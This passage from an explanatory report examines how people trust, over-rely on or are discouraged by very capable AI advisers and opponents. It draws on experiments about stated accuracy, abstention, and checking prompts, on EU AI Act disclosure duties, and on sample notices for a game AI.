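Only one of these experiments used an AI that was probably much better than its users.

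| Experiment | Adviser's accuracy | Users' accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Close to 0%, by design | About 28% |
| Shaw and Nave | About 50%, by design | 46% |
| *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* | No right answers | No right answers |
| Dell'Acqua | About 75%, 85% or 99% | Not reported by HBS AI Institute |

Experiments that use deliberately bad advice give researchers plenty of errors to study, and show that people will follow many of them. They can't show that following the AI is a bad policy when errors are rare, or how many rare errors people would catch. People might catch a smaller share because a long run of good answers gives them less reason to check, or a larger share if the occasional bad answer stands out. The chat-assistant arm of the StarCraft II study has the same weakness because it also used planted errors. Its users were also simulated.

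There is even less evidence about experts. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 recruited novices, who seldom know anything relevant that a strong AI doesn't. An experienced doctor may know something about her patient that the AI doesn't, so an experiment that gives experts case details the AI lacks would better test when they should overrule it.

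## Choosing what to tell people about a very capable AI

Anyone who deploys a strong AI has to decide what to tell people about it. They can say nothing, say that it is an AI, call it superhuman, give its measured success rate, or give the rate along with its known weaknesses. A good description brings people's beliefs closer to the truth. It doesn't have to make them try harder or accept more advice, because some players are right to give up on winning and some advice is wrong.

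| What people read | What it should do to their beliefs | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Leave them to judge the AI by what it does | After the auction, 78% guessed that they had faced an AI, including most of those who had read "a human" | They guess wrong, and EU law usually forbids it |
| "An AI" | Rule out a human, and say little about strength | No detectable effect on bids in the auction | They assume it is as good as the last AI they used |
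| "A superhuman AI" | Raise their estimate of its strength at this task | "Trained to play optimally" lowered bids in the auction, but the StarCraft II study can't isolate the effect of "superhuman" | They take it to mean "unbeatable" or "better at everything" |
| A measured success rate | Move their estimate to the measured figure | Tested with advisers more than with opponents | The average doesn't apply to them, or the AI has changed |
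| The rate and known weaknesses | Let them adjust the figure to their own case | Mostly inference, from cases such as the expert who learned to beat KataGo from game records | They overestimate their chance of using the weakness, or conclude that the AI is bad at everything |

### People expect AI to find the same things hard

"Superhuman" describes success at something people find hard, and readers may draw conclusions from it about the AI's other abilities. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term "human projection" for the assumption that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI. Someone who makes this assumption and sees an AI solve a hard problem will expect it to solve easy ones too.

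They tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model, got 82% right and people got 67%. How hard a problem was for people didn't predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. Yet participants who forecast ChatGPT's answers expected it to do worse on problems people find hard. They also became more confident in it after seeing it solve a hard problem than after seeing it solve an easy one.

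In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and learned after each choice whether the one they picked had answered correctly. The problems came in two colours, one for problems people find easy and one for problems they find hard. Humans were right 78% of the time on the easy problems and 23% on the hard ones, while the AI was right 66% of the time on both. The best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. Over ten problems of each kind, this gives an average of 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything.

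When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 4 to 34 percentage points, so the benefit of a plainer presentation could be small or large. A third of the chatbot group still over-used the AI after 60 rounds of feedback, so experience alone doesn't reliably correct a wrong idea of what an AI can do.

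People can also conclude too much from a failure. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot that was highly accurate overall. Some mistakes were stranger than others. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be less likely to give the second. Among participants who saw the stranger kind of mistake, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind.

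The Go program KataGo loses to a trap that amateurs can learn to avoid, and a player who reads only that may conclude that it is poor at Go. It seems sensible for anyone who publishes an AI's weakness to state the overall success rate alongside it and to name the task that both refer to. This is an inference from the parenting experiment, and designers should test it.

### Outperforming people can put them off

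In *Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People’s Willingness to Collaborate*, Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2025) asked 797 people to imagine finishing a poker tournament and learning that a human or an AI had done as well as they had or better. The participants then rated how willing they would be to work with that player on an unrelated task. They preferred the AI to the human in both cases, but trusted it less, and were less willing to work with it, if it had beaten them.

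*Emotionless competition at work* (2025), a co-author's account from HIIG, adds that people rated the winning AI as less competent, even though they had just read that it outperformed them. The co-author attributes this to threatened self-esteem and advises companies not to present AI as a superior "super brain".

Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Poker rewards bluffing, so people might doubt the honesty of an AI that is very good at it. An experiment with a different game could check this. The participants also only imagined losing, and they rated a hypothetical collaboration instead of choosing whether to accept a specific piece of advice. The result gives a designer some reason not to write "this AI is better than you", but it doesn't show that people would reject good advice after reading that an AI performs better than most experts.

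Asbach and colleagues' result is consistent with Dreyfuss and Raux's, because a person can expect an AI to be good at everything and still not want to work with it.

### Stated accuracy, persuasion and placebo effects

A success rate is more precise than "superhuman", but people also judge an adviser by what they see it do. In 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach reported that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they then observed, and that the effect of the stated accuracy could change with what they observed. If an adviser is right 99% of the time, about 82% of people who see 20 answers will see no mistakes (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), and some may forget that it makes any. A high stated success rate can also lead people to check less, as may have happened with Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

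Persuasive wording makes people more willing to follow advice, whether or not the advice is good. In a 2023 experiment that Asbach describes, 605 people forecast the demand for ten products before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. The advice was the best available, so people should have followed it completely. A persuasive message raised their use of it from 51% to 69%, mainly by increasing trust. Tailoring the message to each person's personality made no further difference. Asbach contrasts this increase with earlier work in which making a complex algorithm more transparent raised its use only from 49% to 56%.

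A message like that would do harm if the advice were wrong. Suppose a manager moves 51% of the way towards the algorithm's forecast without the message and 69% with it, and true demand is 100. If her own forecast is 80 and the algorithm's is 100, she ends at 90.2 without the message and 93.8 with it, so the message reduces her error by 3.6 units. If her own forecast is 100 and the algorithm's is 140, she ends at 120.4 without it and 127.6 with it, so the message increases her error by 7.2. This assumes the message would be equally persuasive when the advice is bad, which nobody tested. A designer who calls an adviser an expert takes a similar risk, because the title doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

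Telling people that an AI is helping them can change how well they perform. In 2024, Agnes Kloft and colleagues falsely told people that an AI would adapt the interface of a letter-recognition task, either to improve their performance or to worsen it. People tended to do better when they believed an AI was present, even if they had read that it would make them worse, and a negative description didn't reliably lower their expectations. This is a placebo effect, caused by expecting help rather than getting it. An experiment on a real AI adviser therefore needs a comparison group that wrongly believes it has one. The study also suggests that a warning may do little to lower high expectations.

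### Advisers that sometimes decline to answer

An adviser can signal its limits by declining some questions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to this. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, each with two good options and several bad ones. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's response, and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial, and on two of the middle four decisions they saw only "No advice available."

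Wolczynski and colleagues then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, where both groups got advice.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the less confident participants could be due to chance, but there is reasonably good evidence that they reacted differently from the self-rated experts (p = 0.016). Among the self-rated experts, having the AI sometimes decline to give advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance. When their first answer was wrong, those who always got advice accepted 56.7% of it early on and 41.4% later. Among those whose AI sometimes declined, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%.

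The paper suggests that constant advice wears experts out because they have to weigh every recommendation against their own view. Experts with the more selective adviser reported less mental effort. But the paper estimates that this explains only about 2.3 points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, so most of the difference needs another explanation.

The experiment can't show whether selective advice reduces overreliance, because the AI never gave wrong advice. It also declined at random, although participants had read that it was choosing when to help. A company that told users this about a real product would have to make it true, and when a very accurate AI declines, users lose advice that would usually have been correct.

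Suppose an AI would get 950 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines the 100 it is least sure of. It would have got 75 of those right and 25 wrong. If its user gets 60 of them right on her own, the final score falls from 950 to 935. If she gets 80 right, it rises to 955. An AI should therefore decline only the questions that its user is likely to answer better than it would.

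### Remedies that don't depend on wording

A designer can also change what people do before or after they see the AI's answer. The table lists four ways to do this, with the measured effect and drawbacks of each.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing advice | Less acceptance of wrong advice, in an experiment that combined it with two similar designs | Time, annoyance, and good advice that people then reject | Tested, but not with a superhuman adviser |
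| Prompts to check | Added friction changes how much people rely on AI, but the size of the effect is unclear | Time, and right answers that people wrongly overrule | Mostly inference |
| Rewards for accuracy, with immediate feedback | People rejected 42.3% of wrong answers instead of 20.0%, and accepted slightly more right ones | Payment, and someone has to know the right answers | Tested with an adviser that was right half the time |
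| Practice | After 60 rounds with feedback, 55% to 73% of people used the AI for the right tasks | Time, and false lessons from a short run of games | Tested for delegation, inference for opponents |

The first row draws on a 2021 experiment in which Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer. These designs reduced overreliance, but people disliked the most effective ones most. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same research as finding that people who enjoy thinking hard are less prone to overreliance.

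Answering first can also make people too attached to their own answer. Everyone in the finance experiment answered first, and the self-rated experts who always got advice rejected more than half of the advice that would have corrected a mistake. The experiment had no group that saw the advice straight away, so we can't tell how much of this rejection came from answering first.

When an AI is very capable, it matters which answers users are prompted to check. Suppose the AI is right 950 times in 1,000, and a user who spends a minute checking each answer catches half of the errors but wrongly overrules 5% of the right answers.

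| When she checks | Time | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 minutes | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Every answer | 1,000 minutes | 25 | 47.5 | 927.5 |
| Only the 100 answers the AI is least sure of | 100 minutes | 12.5 | 3.75 | 958.75 |

The last row again assumes that those 100 answers contain half of the AI's errors. That requires reliable estimates of when the AI might be wrong, which Ibrahim and colleagues point out are still hard to obtain for language models. A designer without them might prompt users to look for a specific fact that the AI didn't have, such as a patient's recent travel, though this advice is also untested.

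The best evidence is for rewards. It comes from Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but people there also got immediate feedback, and in many jobs nobody knows for months whether an answer was right. Without feedback, paying people helped only a little when Marcoccia and colleagues gave them a bad adviser.

A few practice games against an AI opponent can mislead players. A player with a 15% chance of winning each game has about a 20% chance of losing all ten practice games, and could become more convinced that the AI is unbeatable. Organisers could instead let players practise from a position in which the AI is known to make mistakes. This would teach players the weakness quickly but exaggerate how often they would get to exploit it, so organisers should also tell them how often people win from the normal starting position.

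### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know they are interacting with one by the start of the interaction. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, confirm that the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, did not change this date. Companies that breach the requirement can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026).

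The duty doesn't apply if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI, and some law enforcement systems are also exempt. Mondaq reports that the Commission reads "obvious" narrowly. Most people have heard of chatbots, but they may not recognise one in a particular conversation.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice must make clear that the other party is artificial, in plain view and not only in the terms and conditions. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or systems that children use. Describing the technology or its capabilities isn't enough by itself. "You are facing our strongest opponent yet" would therefore not satisfy the duty, because the opponent could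 be a person. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The duty to say that a system is an AI doesn't cover how good the system is, how often it fails or what its weaknesses are, although other parts of the Act may require more of systems that it classes as high-risk. Yet the Commission gives avoiding overreliance as one purpose of the notice. Shaw and Nave's participants knew they were consulting a chatbot and still followed most of its wrong answers. There is little reason to expect the notice to prevent overreliance, although it may prevent deception.

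The disclosure duty seems to cover game opponents, since the Commission counts an exchange of actions as interaction, as well as conversation. This would affect games that add AI players who pass for people, as PUBG did to encourage beginners. A designer who wants that benefit in the EU may have to find out whether AI players still encourage beginners who know they are AI. Bots that follow simple scripts may not count as AI under the Act.

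### Three notices for an AI that wins 97 matches in 100

Suppose a company has a game AI that won 97 of 100 test matches against ranked players, each of whom played once and was paid for winning. The company could draft three notices:

- **Notice A:** "Your opponent is an AI."
- **Notice B:** "Your opponent is a superhuman AI."
- **Notice C:** "Your opponent is an AI. It won 97 of 100 test matches against ranked players. Players in the top tenth won 3 of their 10 matches. The rest won none of their 90."

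The breakdown by rank in notice C is invented, but it shows why the company should look for a real one. An overall win rate of 3% for human players (95% confidence interval about 0.6% to 8.5%) suggests that nobody should expect to win. But a top player's chance might be around 30%, though the interval is about 7% to 65% because it is based on only ten matches. The company should test more top players before it prints that line.

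A player who reads notice A will probably rely on her experience of other games, where "AI" often means an easy opponent for beginners. Notice B will probably make her think she has no chance. It may also be false, because beating 97 of 100 ranked players doesn't show that the AI outperforms the best ones. Notice C should lead a top player to think she can win, and an ordinary ranked player to think she almost certainly can't. These are inferences, since nobody has tested the notices.

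We can compare the notices using the earlier values of 100 for a win and 10 for playing for time. We assume that the test results give players' true chances, that one player in ten is a top player, that everyone who reads notice A plays to win, and that everyone who reads notice B plays for time.

| Notice | Cost to a top player | Cost to another player | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "an AI" | 0 | 10 | 9 |
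| B: "superhuman" | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| C: results by rank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these assumptions, notice B does less harm on average than notice A, because it stops most players from trying for a win they won't get. It harms only the strongest players, since no one else has a real chance of winning. A notice with only the overall figure, "it won 97 of 100 matches", could have the same effect as notice B. The result would be different for players who enjoy attacking even when they lose.

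The company might also want to tell people about a weakness, such as "it defends badly against early attacks". Three losses are too few to establish this, even if all came from early attacks, so the company would first have to test the attack with new players. If the attack works and the company publishes it, the 97% figure will soon be out of date.

Before release, the company could test the notices in four steps:

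1. Ask a few dozen players to explain each notice in their own words, and rewrite anything they misread.
2. Recruit new players, including extra top players, and ask each how likely a win would have to be for her to try for it.
3. Show each player one notice at random. Ask how many of 100 players of her rank would beat this AI if they tried to win throughout, and what her own chance would be.
4. Let everyone play the same AI, and record whether they attack when they have the chance.

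The main result should be the share of players whose estimate of their own chance of winning falls on one side of their threshold while the measured win rate for their rank falls on the other. This counts both ordinary players who wrongly expect to win and top players who wrongly give up. The company needs about 180 players per notice, or 540 in all, to detect a difference between 20% and 35% while allowing for three comparisons between notices. It should report top players separately, and needs about 540 more of them to draw firm conclusions about that group.

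### Whether people are entitled to know

People may be entitled to know what they are facing even if the truth discourages them. An experiment showing that players try hardest when they aren't told therefore wouldn't settle whether to tell them. The Commission gives personal autonomy and human dignity as grounds for the AI notice, alongside practical aims such as preventing fraud.

The argument is strongest when a person has something at stake. An opponent's strength is relevant to someone deciding whether to spend money and an afternoon on a tournament. If the organisers hide it to keep her trying, they are using her effort for their own purposes. In Chua and colleagues' small human sample, players found the superhuman AI less fair when they knew what it was. If that result is real, it is a poor argument for secrecy, because it suggests that players would object to the contest if they understood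 it.

One objection is that a right to know what you are facing doesn't obviously include a right to every statistic about it. Telling people that an opponent is an AI is easy to justify, since they can't always tell and may behave differently towards a person, but how much they should learn about its strength is less clear. A reasonable minimum might be whatever the organisers know that could change a player's mind about taking part, which would include a 97% win rate but not how the AI learned to play.

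Another objection is that some people would rather not know how capable an AI is. A player may enjoy a match more if she can't look up her odds, and a student may want to attempt a problem without being told that an AI can solve it easily. Designers can respect this by telling people that the opponent is an AI and letting them choose whether to see its record, rather than withholding the record from everyone.

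A right to know also doesn't justify using the word "superhuman" if people misunderstand it. If a player has a 30% chance of winning but concludes from that word that she can't win, she hasn't learned how strong the AI is. If the organisers have its results by player rank, they should give her those instead.
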